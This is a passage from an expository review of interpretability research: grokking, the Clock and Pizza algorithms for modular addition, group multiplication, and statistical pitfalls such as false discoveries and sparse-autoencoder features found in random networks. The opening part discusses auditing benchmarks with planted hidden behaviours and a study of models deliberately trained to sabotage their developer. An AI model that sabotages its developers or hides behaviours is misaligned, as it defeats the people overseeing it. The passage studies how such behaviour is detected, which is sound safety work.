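Zhong and colleagues add that their setting is favourable, so methods that fail in it are unlikely to work in a real audit. That is reasonable for the tools as they used them, but less convincing for sparse autoencoders in general, since an autoencoder trained on the altered model might have learned different features. Success in Pando or AuditBench is also harder to extend to open search, because the instructions provide several answers that an auditor would otherwise have to find.

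The AuditBench investigator's success rate does not show whether it can tell when a model has no hidden behaviour, because every model it examines has a planted one. Its instructions encourage it to finish with close to ten candidates if the evidence allows, and to keep the doubtful ones, so it might produce a similar list for an unaltered model. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) did include harmless models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of the two benign ones. But with only two benign models, an auditor who wrongly flags half of all benign models would still clear both a quarter of the time. The saboteurs had also not learned to hide what they were doing.

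AuditBench also does not test whether an investigator can tell how many hidden behaviours a model has, because one match counts as a success. Pando tests a small version of this problem, since the analyst does not know how many fields the rule uses. With only the ten examples, the F1 score for identifying the fields fell from 92.5% for one-field rules to 34.0% for four-field rules.

Pando leaves the analyst much less doubt about what kind of thing could affect a model's answers. The analyst sees ten named fields and is instructed to identify which of them matter and at what thresholds. If the answers also depended on the length of the description or the order of the fields, the analyst would have no field to name and little reason to look for that dependence. Zhong and colleagues suggest extending the testbed to rules based on properties that the input does not state directly.

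## Results in which nobody had specified the structure

Researchers who train small networks on arithmetic have no list comparable to the ten named fields that Pando's analysts start with. They know the task completely, because a formula produces every training example, but a network could compute that formula in many ways, and nobody has specified which one it will learn. Several of the strongest candidates for a real discovery come from such networks.

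### Addition on a circle

Modular addition adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by a fixed number called the modulus, so 3 + 6 gives 2 when the modulus is 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add pairs of numbers with a modulus of 113. It learned from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these but did badly on the rest, until its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes through the data. Nanda and colleagues wanted to explain this delayed generalisation, which researchers call grokking.

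The training labels specified only the sum. Someone guessing the network's method might have suggested that it adds the two numbers and subtracts 113 if the total is 113 or more. A probe for the sum could have succeeded without showing whether that guess was right.

Tom Lieberum, one of the five researchers, built a minimal version of the network and noticed a surprising periodicity inside it. As an input number goes from 0 to 112, many of the network's internal values rise and fall in regular waves. One neuron's activity goes through 42 cycles over that range. Nanda then worked out the algorithm from the weights. He told the podcast AXRP (2023) that this took a week and a half of staring at the weights and another week or two of refinement. He said the answer was "emphatically not obvious in foresight".

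Because of these waves, the discrete Fourier transform was a suitable tool. It rewrites any list of 113 numbers as a constant plus sine and cosine waves at 56 frequencies. A list with no periodic pattern generally requires most of those frequencies, but the network's embedding matrix, which turns each input number into a vector, required only six. Later parts of the network used five of those six, with 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 cycles.

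For a frequency k and modulus P, let w = 2πk/P. The algorithm has four steps:

1. The embedding represents a as the pair cos(wa), sin(wa), which is a point on a circle, and does the same for b.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine the two points using the identities
 cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
 sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. The output layer gives each possible answer c the score
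 cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)
4. The output layer adds up these scores over the five frequencies, and the answer with the highest total wins.

Adding two numbers thus means rotating a point through one angle and then the other. A full turn brings the point back to where it started, so the sum wraps around automatically.

The sines and cosines in the first step are easy to produce, because the embedding only has to store a value for each of 113 inputs. The third step is easy too, since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed weights. The hard part is multiplying cos(wa) by cos(wb), when both depend on the input. In his first write-up, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (2022), Nanda describes attention as the obvious way to do this and says he was very surprised that the network also used ReLUs. He gives the approximation

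ReLU(0.5 + cos(wa) + cos(wb)) ≈ 0.71 + 0.695cos(wa) + 0.695cos(wb) + 0.43cos(wa)cos(wb)

whose last term is the product the network needs. Later weights can cancel the others.

### A worked example, and why one frequency is not enough

Take a modulus of 7, a single frequency k = 1, and the sum 3 + 6. Each step round the circle is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees, so 3 is at 154.3 degrees and 6 is at 308.6 degrees. Their coordinates are (−0.901, 0.434) and (0.623, −0.782). The identities give

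cos(w(3 + 6)) = (−0.901)(0.623) − (0.434)(−0.782) = −0.22
sin(w(3 + 6)) = (0.434)(0.623) + (−0.901)(−0.782) = 0.97

That point is at 102.9 degrees, which is the position of 2. The scores for the seven possible answers are:

| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The correct answer, 2, scores 1, and the nearest wrong answers, 1 and 3, each score 0.62. With a modulus of 113, the positions on the circle are closer together, and the nearest wrong answers score cos(2π/113), or 0.998, only 0.0015 below the correct answer. The network turns scores into probabilities with a softmax, so it would have to multiply the scores by about 3,000 to make the correct answer 100 times as probable as either of the nearest wrong ones. That would take large weights, which the training procedure penalises.

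Each frequency leaves the same narrow gap between the correct answer and its nearest rivals, but the rivals differ. At frequency 14, they are the answers eight away from the correct one, because 14 × 8 is 112, one short of a full cycle of 113. At frequency 35, those same answers score −0.99. The waves all peak at the correct answer, so when the network adds them together, they reinforce each other there and largely cancel elsewhere. If the five frequencies in the trained network had equal weight, the correct answer would average 1 and its best rival about 0.52. Multiplying that average by about 10 would make the correct answer 100 times as probable as that rival.

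### Confirming the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues tested this account by replacing or deleting parts of the computation. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the output scores. Replacing the scores with that sum reduced the loss (the measure of error that training minimises) from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss significantly, while deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%. The output layer reads ten directions from the MLP activations, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Removing those ten directions raised the loss to 5.27, worse than guessing at random among 113 answers (4.73).

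The account also helped explain why generalisation comes so suddenly, although it had not been fitted to that question. Nanda and colleagues measured the loss at earlier stages of training using only the five key frequencies. This loss began to fall well before accuracy on unseen pairs improved. They concluded that the network builds the rotation algorithm gradually, between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, and that accuracy jumps when the network then discards what it had memorised.

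An analyst who knew the earlier work could have expected the embeddings to form a circle. Fourier transforms are standard mathematics, and *The Clock and the Pizza*, a later paper on the same task, credits a 2022 paper by Liu and colleagues with the observation that embeddings in such networks form circles. Nanda also told AXRP that a researcher at DeepMind had come up with the algorithm independently, and that the method now seemed obvious to him. But a circle alone does not determine how the network combines two points on it, and another group soon found that networks can do this in more than one way.

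### A second algorithm for the same task

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the rotation method the Clock. They trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. Model B had ordinary attention, while Model A had constant attention, which combined the two input vectors in fixed proportions and could not multiply them. Both models learned circular embeddings and could solve the task, but Model A differed from the Clock in two ways.

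The Clock's scores generally respond differently to small changes in the embeddings of a and b. Zhong and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between the two responses was 99% for Model A and 33% for Model B. Also, Model A's score for the correct answer depended on the difference between a and b. In the Clock, it depends only on a + b − c, which is always zero for the correct answer.

They worked out a procedure that would behave this way and named it the Pizza. The network averages the two points, which gives

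½(Eₐ + E_b) = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

where Eₐ and E_b are the positions of a and b on the circle. The direction depends only on the sum, so all pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre. The network only has to work out which line is closest. The region around each line looks like two opposite slices of pizza.

A line has no preferred end, so the network needs absolute values to treat its two halves alike. These are easy for a ReLU layer, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t then converts the half-angle w(a + b)/2 into the full angle. The resulting score is

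|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

which is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are.

With a modulus of 7 and one frequency, 4 + 5 and 3 + 6 both give 2. The Clock gives the correct answer a score of 1 for both sums. The Pizza gives it 0.90 for 4 + 5 but only 0.22 for 3 + 6, because 3 and 6 are almost opposite each other on the circle and their midpoint is close to the centre. The ranking of the answers is the same. With a modulus of 12, 1 and 7 are exactly opposite, so every answer scores zero at that frequency and the network has to use other frequencies.

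Zhong and colleagues tested for this weakness by reducing the embeddings to a single circle. Model A's accuracy dropped to zero at particular differences between the inputs, as expected for the Pizza, while Model B's accuracy did not vary with the difference. For that circle, the Pizza formula explained 99.2% of the variation in Model A's scores, compared with 75.4% for the Clock formula.

The wrong formula explained 75.4% of the variation because it shares a factor with the right one, so explained variation alone is not a safe way to confirm an algorithm. An analyst who knew only the Clock might have taken this figure as moderate support for it and attributed the rest to noise. Checking whether the correct answer's score depends on the difference between the inputs was a better test, because it does so under only one of the two algorithms.

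Zhong and colleagues blended ordinary and constant attention in different proportions to see what determines which algorithm a network learns. Networks tended to learn the Pizza when attention was mostly constant and the Clock when it was mostly ordinary, with a fairly sharp change in between. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to learn the Clock. Some networks seemed to use the Clock at some frequencies and the Pizza at others.

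The Clock is still a good account of the ordinary transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, but it does not describe every small network that learns modular addition. An answer key written in early 2023 would probably have listed only the Clock, and a grader using that key would have marked a correct description of Model A as wrong.

### Networks that multiply group elements

Modular addition forms a group, which is a set with a rule for combining any two elements so that each combination can be undone. Another group is S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Combining a and b in S₅ means carrying out b and then a. Researchers have given two accounts of how networks learn to combine these rearrangements.

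Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalised the rotation algorithm. In their account, the network represents each element g as a matrix ρ(g), chosen so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements:

ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab)

The score for an answer c is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹. If c is correct, this product is the identity matrix, which has the largest trace. In modular addition, ρ(a) can be a rotation by the angle wa, so the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the Clock's score.

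A simple choice for S₅ is the 5×5 matrices that rearrange the five objects. The trace then counts how many objects are back where they started after applying b, then a, then the reverse of c. All five are back if c is the correct answer, and three are if c differs from the correct answer by a single swap.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander et al., 2023) explained such networks through subgroups, smaller groups inside the full one. The 24 rearrangements that leave the fifth object in place form a subgroup of S₅. Sorting all 120 by where they send the fifth object gives five sets of 24, called cosets. In this account, the network's neurons track which coset an input belongs to. In principle, a network can then find the answer without multiplying matrices. The fifth object's final position depends only on where b sends it and where a sends whatever is in that position, and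 enough facts of this kind identify the whole rearrangement.

These accounts are hard to tell apart because coset membership corresponds to a single matrix entry. For example, one entry of a rearrangement's 5×5 matrix shows whether the rearrangement leaves the fifth object in place. These matrices split into a constant part and a four-dimensional part called the standard representation, so a neuron that tracks these cosets uses only those two parts. An analyst who found activity concentrated there could count it as evidence for either account.

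Counting the distinct values a neuron takes would be more informative. A neuron that responds only to where the fifth object goes can take just five values, while one that reads an arbitrary combination of entries from the standard representation could take 120, one for each rearrangement of the five objects.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) connects the two accounts through what it calls ρ-sets, small sets of vectors that the representation's matrices permute. If a network projects its inputs onto such a set, the result is constant on the cosets of a particular subgroup. For the standard representation of S₅, the smallest useful ρ-set has five vectors, and the subgroup consists of the permutations that fix one of the five objects. A network that learns these vectors can therefore use a representation and track cosets at the same time.

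Knowing the multiplication table of S₅ would not have decided between the two accounts, because both produce the right answers and the table doesn't specify how a neuron should respond. The later work showed that the accounts describe some of the same patterns in different terms, rather than simply rejecting one of them. This overlap makes it hard to state exactly what each group discovered.

Researchers have continued to ask whether one algorithm covers all these cases. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that earlier researchers found no similarities across group tasks, and that one-layer transformers learned substantially fewer frequencies than one-layer MLPs on modular addition alone. It also mentions a later proof that one of the solutions learned for modular addition maximises the margin, which is roughly the gap between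 the scores of the correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer for weights of a given size. Such a proof can explain why training favours a solution, but researchers still have to check that a particular network uses it.

### Multiplication and the wrong set of waves

A network can seem to have no simple algorithm because the analyst describes its activity in the wrong terms. Researchers had found that networks needed waves at all frequencies for modular multiplication, which suggested a messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the choice of waves. The usual Fourier transform uses waves that repeat each time the input increases by a fixed amount, which suits addition, but multiplication requires waves that repeat each time the input is multiplied by a fixed factor.

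With a modulus of 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3:

| Power | 3¹ | 3² | 3³ | 3⁴ | 3⁵ | 3⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

To multiply 3 by 6 modulo 7, a network can write them as 3¹ and 3³, add the exponents, and look up 3⁴, which is 4 modulo 7, the same remainder as 18. These exponents are called discrete logarithms. They wrap round after six, so a network can add them on a circle with six positions. With waves defined over the exponents, the embedding needed only a few frequencies and the neurons formed clear clusters, one for each frequency.

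This resembles the "mine" and "theirs" encoding in Othello-GPT, where a change of labels made a complicated representation look simple. The result was not entirely unexpected, because *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026), published a few months earlier, had already noted that multiplication with a prime modulus has the same kind of Fourier description as addition. That paper's main experiments build the known circular structure into the network from the start, to try to make it skip the long period of memorisation.

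Other researchers have also started from the algorithm for addition. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained an image-generating network to add numbers shown as pictures. Although the architecture was new, researchers now expected the structure, so the paper tested the network's activations against the published trigonometric identities and found a good fit.

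*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) went further and assumed an algorithm based on these identities, because its networks had attention. That assumption is reasonable for networks close to the one Nanda and colleagues studied, but Zhong and colleagues had already found that width and the strength of attention affect whether a network learns the Clock or the Pizza, and that some networks learn neither.

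### What counts as a discovery

To compare these results with others, it helps to set out what a discovery requires. Three criteria seem reasonable:

- A known process generated the data or the altered behaviour, so researchers can check what the network had to learn.
- The structure did not appear in the analyst's hypothesis, the training labels or the answer key.
- Later work confirmed the structure by an intervention or a proof.

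The middle criterion depends on written records, because a structure can seem obvious in hindsight, as the rotation algorithm now does to Nanda. The discoverers can confirm the structure themselves, though independent confirmation is more convincing.

Some recent searches meet only part of this standard. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia-14M, a small language model. They estimated how each of its attention heads would respond if a particular next token (roughly, a word) in a particular context carried slightly more weight in the training data. They did this for 780,000 examples and grouped those with similar responses. This gave 510 clusters, including exponents of 2 in formulas, opening brackets in multiple-choice answers, and commas in lists of email addresses.

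Nobody had specified these clusters, and half of them matched features from a sparse autoencoder trained on a larger Pythia model. But the model learned from natural text, so there is no independent record of the patterns it contains. The agreement shows that two unsupervised methods find some of the same structure. For the unmatched half, it is unclear whether the autoencoder missed a pattern or the clustering produced one that the model does not use.

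*Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (Cho, Roh and Kim, 2026) has a similar problem but stronger causal evidence. The researchers sampled 500 of a language model's answers to each of 300 ambiguous questions, without choosing a target answer beforehand. They grouped the answers by both their meaning and the internal features that contributed to them. They then steered the model using features from one group and tested whether answers in that group became relatively more likely. This can confirm that the features influence the output, but no known process specifies which groups should exist.

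### Eleven results compared

The table codes eleven results by level of prior specification, from level 1, where the analyst had the variable and its labels, to level 5, where the analyst had no particular question. A variable counts as new if nobody had named that property in advance, an encoding if a familiar variable takes an unexpected form, and an algorithm if the network computes a familiar result in an unexpected way.

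| Result | Level | What was new | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition by rotation (Nanda and colleagues) | 4 | Algorithm | Some parts of the network remain unexplained |
| Addition by averaging (Zhong and colleagues) | 4 | Algorithm | The main analysis leaves out networks without circular embeddings |
| Group multiplication by matrices (Chughtai and colleagues) | 3 | Algorithm | It extends the rotation result and has a rival |
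| Group multiplication by cosets (Stander and colleagues) | 4 | Algorithm | It overlaps with the matrix account |
| Multiplication by logarithms (*The Discrete-Log Clock*) | 3 | Encoding | The mathematics was already in print |
| Addition in an image generator (*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization*) | 1 | Neither variable, encoding nor algorithm | The researchers tested published identities |
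| "Mine" and "theirs" in Othello-GPT | 1 | Encoding | The analyst chose the labels before the successful test |
| Many discs combined with few legal moves, in Zhang's Othello network | 2 | Variable | Both parts were on the list |
| A line of five white discs, in Huben's Othello network | 5 | Variable | Huben inferred it from a few boards |
| Adding 36 and 59 in a language model, by Lindsey and colleagues | 4 | Algorithm | No known process generated the training text |
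| Extra user messages from AuditBench models | 3 | Behaviour | The evidence came from transcripts, not from inside the network |

The two algorithms for modular addition meet all three criteria most clearly. The extra user messages are also a strong case, because correcting the training data removed them, but nobody needed to look inside the network to find them. The group results are harder to judge because the two accounts support each other on the claim that networks exploit the structure of the group, but partly conflict on the exact computation.

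Several of the codes are debatable. The "mine" and "theirs" result is at level 1 because the successful probe had labels for both, but it would be at level 4 if its code were based on the earlier stage, when Nanda had only an outcome to explain. Zhong and colleagues' result could also be at level 3, since they knew they were looking for an alternative to the Clock.

The best-supported new algorithms are at level 4, where the analyst had a complete task to explain, perhaps because such a task lets the analyst recognise success. Nanda and colleagues could tell that five cosines were nearly the whole explanation because the network still worked without the rest. Huben had no equivalent test for the line of five discs.

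The researchers described all eleven results with existing concepts, such as circles, logarithms, subgroups and board positions. They had not expected the particular networks they studied to use those concepts.

### Why the table gives no rate

The results in the table were selected because they are well known or illustrate a particular level, so they cannot be used to estimate how often interpretability research discovers unanticipated structure. That estimate would also require knowing, for example, how many networks researchers tried to reverse engineer or how many features they examined, and most failed attempts are unpublished.

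Structure that nobody had specified is hard to publish as a result of its own unless somebody has explained it. Nanda was unusually open in his first write-up about findings he had not explained. One of the six frequencies in the embedding was absent from the neurons' clusters, and he did not know why. Another cluster of neurons was always on and matched no particular frequency, and he was not sure what it was for. There was also a small, sudden change at around 43,000 passes through the data, which he had not investigated properly.

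Zhong and colleagues classed a network as circular if its embedding scored at least 99.5% on a measure of how closely it follows sine and cosine waves. Among transformers that solved the task perfectly, only 34.31% of those with one layer passed, compared with 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08% of those with two, three and four layers. The others had embeddings shaped like lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left a detailed analysis of them for future work.

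The threshold is strict, and the networks varied widely in how much ordinary attention they had, so these figures do not show that two thirds of one-layer networks use an unknown algorithm. But the Clock and the Pizza are the best-understood algorithms partly because researchers focused on networks with circular embeddings. The features that Zhang could not explain in the Othello network are a similar gap in understanding.

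The choice of task adds another bias. Nanda says he chose, partly by accident, a problem that was unusually easy to interpret, with a small model and a clean algorithmic task. Modular addition and group multiplication also have well-developed mathematical theories, so an analyst who notices a regular pattern can look for an existing concept that fits it. If a network computed something just as regular but without such a theory, an analyst would see the same periodic plots or clustered neurons but have no trigonometric identity to compare them with, and might well leave the structure unexplained.

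## False discoveries in searches without a hypothesis

The analysts who worked out how a network does modular addition could check their account against a complete task. In an open search, such as reading through the features of a sparse autoencoder, an analyst looks at many possible patterns and reports the ones that stand out. Some stand out by chance, and others because of how the method works. The same evidence is therefore weaker for a pattern found this way than for a hypothesis the analyst named in advance.

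### How many matches chance produces

Suppose an analyst compares 1,024 features with 192 yes-or-no properties of an Othello board, the numbers in Huben's experiment. That makes 1,024 × 192 = 196,608 comparisons. For each one the analyst calculates a p-value, the probability of a relation at least that strong if the feature and the property were unrelated, and counts any p-value below 0.001 as a match. If no feature had anything to do with the board, the analyst should still expect 196,608 × 0.001, or about 197 matches. (Huben's own count avoided this problem, because chance almost never produces an AUROC above 0.9 in a large sample.)

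The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable risk of any false match by the number of comparisons. For a risk of 5%, the threshold becomes 0.05/196,608, or about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷.

The stricter threshold also removes real findings. Suppose 100 of the pairs have a weak but real correlation of 0.04, and the analyst has 10,000 positions. The measured correlations will average four standard errors above zero. Of the 100 pairs, 76 should reach the 3.29 standard errors needed for a p-value below 0.001, but only 12 should reach the 5.15 needed to pass the Bonferroni threshold.

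The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the average share of false matches among those reported, here to 10%, rather than the risk of reporting any. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most 0.1 × k/196,608, and reports the first k matches.

| Rule | Real relations found, out of 100 | False matches expected |
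|---|---|---|
| p below 0.001 | 76 | 197 |
| Bonferroni | 12 | 0.05 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% | 41 | 4.5 |
| p below 0.001, then a corrected test on 10,000 new positions | 46 | 0.04 |

With the first rule, only 76 of about 273 matches are real, or 28%. If the analyst had tested a single hypothesis that was as likely to be true as false, a match under the same rule would make it about 99.9% likely to be true. The difference comes entirely from the number of false candidates tested.

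In an open search, nobody knows how many comparisons the analyst has made, because an analyst who reads boards by eye also considers lines, clusters and shapes without keeping a tally. The 192 properties form 18,336 pairs, and testing those as well takes nearly 19 million comparisons. Even a small sample of boards can produce false discoveries. Suppose the analyst looks only at the three boards on which a feature is most active, and each property is present on a fifth of all boards. The chance that all three boards share a given property is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If the properties are independent, the analyst should expect to find one or two shared properties even when the feature means nothing.

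Fresh data solves this problem. In the last row of the table, the analyst tests the 273 matches on new positions at a threshold of 0.05/273. This correction depends only on the number of matches retested, so the analyst doesn't need to know how many patterns they searched to find them. The second test catches matches that arose by chance in the first sample, but not patterns that recur in every sample for reasons unrelated to what the network learned.

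### Networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where activity predicted the photographs' emotional content, because it did not correct for multiple comparisons.

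The paper repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model, with random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some of the network's principal components (the directions along which its activations vary most) correlated with whether the review was positive, with p-values below 0.05. A correction would probably remove these correlations. But a probe could also predict the sentiment to some extent, and more data would not necessarily change that, because a random network turns different words into different vectors, so its activations can retain information about the words.

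Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether common measures of sparse autoencoder quality can tell a trained network from a random one. They used Pythia language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

- the trained model;
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept;
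- the model as it was before training began;
- a control, in which the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding.

Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on 100 million tokens of text and sampled 100 features from each. Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each feature from examples. They then gave the model passages with some tokens marked, and it used the description to judge whether the feature was active on those tokens. They scored these judgements by AUROC.

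The trained and random models had similar scores, well above those of the control. Reconstruction measures, such as the share of variance explained, were also broadly similar for trained and random models. Training some of the autoencoders on a billion tokens gave similar results. An analyst who saw only the scores could have concluded that a network with random weights contained thousands of meaningful features.

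One possible explanation is that the text already has the structure that sparse autoencoders look for. Suppose an input vector is a sum of a few directions out of many, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

which is again a sum of a few directions, with the same strengths z. The random layer has changed the directions but not the sparse pattern. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small simulations that random networks can make their inputs look sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

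A different measure did separate the models. For each feature, Heap and colleagues calculated how its activity was spread across tokens,

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the activity that falls on token t. If a feature is active on only one token, H is zero. If its activity is spread evenly over eight tokens, H is 3 bits. Features from the random models tended to have low values at every layer. One was active on "Fest", as in "Comic Fest", and another on "Pul", mostly in "Pulitzer". In the trained models the values rose with depth, and some features were active on many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions. Heap and colleagues conclude that high average description scores are not enough to establish that a network has learned something complex. They do not claim that autoencoders find nothing of interest in trained models.

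The choice of measure therefore matters a great deal. Karvonen and colleagues' board measures distinguished a trained chess network from a random one, because nothing in a random network would make a knight's position easy to read.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used random weights in part of the autoencoder instead of in the network. When either the encoder or the decoder kept its random weights, the autoencoder scored only 3% to 8% below a fully trained one on a test that uses five features to predict a known concept. A good score on that test is therefore weak evidence that training found the right directions.

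Random networks can also provide a formal test. The analyst runs the whole analysis on B randomised copies and compares the results with those for the trained network. If the trained network scores higher than every copy, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 copies are enough for a value below 0.05. The test catches patterns that come from the text or the architecture. It can be too strict for individual features, since a trained network may well use a feature for the word "security" that a random network would also yield. Only an intervention can show whether the trained network uses it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its statistical framework. That is reasonable while the analyst is collecting candidates, but the exemption should end when the analyst reports one as a discovery.

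For a search like AuditBench, the equivalent control is a model with nothing planted in it. An analyst who reports a hidden behaviour in every model would fail this control. Treutlein and colleagues' test included two such models. An analyst who raises no false alarm on either could still have a false alarm rate as high as 78%, at the 95% confidence level. If the analyst raises none on 20 models, the upper limit falls to 14%, and with 59 models it falls to 5%. Unlike a random network, however, these models learned from ordinary training data, so a surprising claim about one of them may be true.

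### Features that depend on the random seed

A sparse autoencoder starts from random weights, and different starting weights can lead to different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured this difference by training pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random seed.

The features have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose paired each feature in one autoencoder with one in the other, using an algorithm that maximizes the average similarity. They ran it once on the directions that read features from the activations and once on the directions that rebuild the activations. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both runs, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (an angle of at most about 46 degrees) in each.

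Autoencoders for Pythia 160M, with about 32,000 features each, shared 42% of their features. Those for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 each, shared 30%. In a comparison of nine autoencoders for the Pythia model, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight.

Many unshared features were hard to describe, but some were not. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. Its closest match in an autoencoder trained with another seed responded to fragments of words. An analyst who trained only that second autoencoder might never have seen the court-citation feature.

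The overlap depends on the settings. It fell with larger dictionaries and more active features per input, and rose with longer training. Autoencoders with the older L1 penalty shared more features than TopK ones, and earlier studies of small L1 autoencoders on GPT-2 found that over 90% of features were shared. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses.

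More data helps, but reconstruction quality is a poor guide to how much data is enough. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction was already close to the reference after 5 million tokens, but only 2% of features strictly matched the reference. After 50 million tokens, 29% did.

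A feature that does not recur across seeds is not necessarily noise. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that unstable features fall into small groups of dimensions that do recur. Two autoencoders may learn the same group but split it into different directions. In that case the analyst can report the group as a finding, but not any single direction within it.

There is also evidence that features are more stable than these figures suggest. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that if a model's representations are built from a fixed set of features, larger autoencoders should recover more of them, starting with the most common. They tested this on two text embedding models. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072. Pairs of autoencoders trained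 on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, while principal components mostly had no matches. These tests varied dictionary size and training data, so they don't directly contradict the results on seeds.

The theory fits one of Paulo and Belrose's findings, that the features active most often were the most likely to appear under every seed. This is a problem for discovery because unanticipated structure may well be rare. Requiring agreement across seeds filters out features that are accidents of one training run, but it can also discard real ones. Suppose each run has a 30% chance of learning a certain rare feature. Two runs will both find it only 9% of the time, but with nine runs, at least two will find it 80% of the time. An analyst who wants to keep rare features should therefore train many autoencoders and require agreement between only a few. Requiring agreement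 does not filter out the patterns that appear in random networks, since a feature for "Fest" could turn up under every seed.

### Real structure that a search misses

An open search can also overlook something the network relies on. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to report two properties of a list of 32 zeros and ones. The easy property was the value of one number in the list, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The networks learned both perfectly and gave a separate answer for each, so the two properties mattered equally to the output.

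Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that, in the last layer before the output, the easy property explained over half of the variance in the activations and the hard one only about 5%. A plot of the two largest principal components showed two clean clusters, one for each value of the easy property, and almost no trace of the hard one. An analyst who relied on that plot would have concluded that the network did something very simple.

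The 2024 experiments suggest two causes of this bias. One is that the network learns the easy property first, and whatever it learns first tends to be represented more strongly. Training on the hard property first narrowed the gap but did not close it. The other is that a network can compute a complicated property in several ways. "Exactly one of X and Y is true" can be built from "X or Y" and "not both", or from "X without Y" and "Y without X". These leave different intermediate values in the activations, which spreads the variance over more directions. The bias appeared in several architectures, although some combinations of architecture, task and training method weakened or reversed it.

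A small calculation shows why variance is a bad measure of importance. Let e and h be the easy and hard properties, each equal to +1 or −1, and suppose that the activation is

x = 3eu + hv

where u and v are perpendicular directions of length 1. The easy property accounts for 9/10 of the variance, but the output layer can read h just as reliably as e, because the component along v always has the right sign.

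A sparse autoencoder can miss h altogether. For a component of size s on its own direction, the loss is (s − c)² + αc, where c is the strength the autoencoder gives that component. The loss is lowest when c is s − α/2, or zero if that is negative. With α at 2, the easy component gets a strength of 2 and the hard one gets 0, so the autoencoder drops a direction that one of the network's two answers depends on completely.

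Comparisons between networks have the same weakness. Representational similarity analysis checks whether two networks treat the same pairs of inputs as similar. By this measure, networks trained on both properties were very similar to networks trained only on the easy one and quite unlike those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard property were not particularly similar even to each other, although they all computed the same thing. Using agreement across networks as evidence would therefore also have favoured the easy property.

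Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data without decrypting it, as an extreme case. A toy version for addition works modulo 100. Adding the secret keys 47 and 85 to the numbers 12 and 30 encrypts them as 59 and 15. The computer adds these to get 74. Anyone with the keys can subtract their sum, which is 32 modulo 100, to recover the correct answer, 42. If the keys are random and change each time, someone without them can learn nothing about 12, 30 or 42 from 59, 15 and 74. Full versions allow any combination of additions and multiplications.

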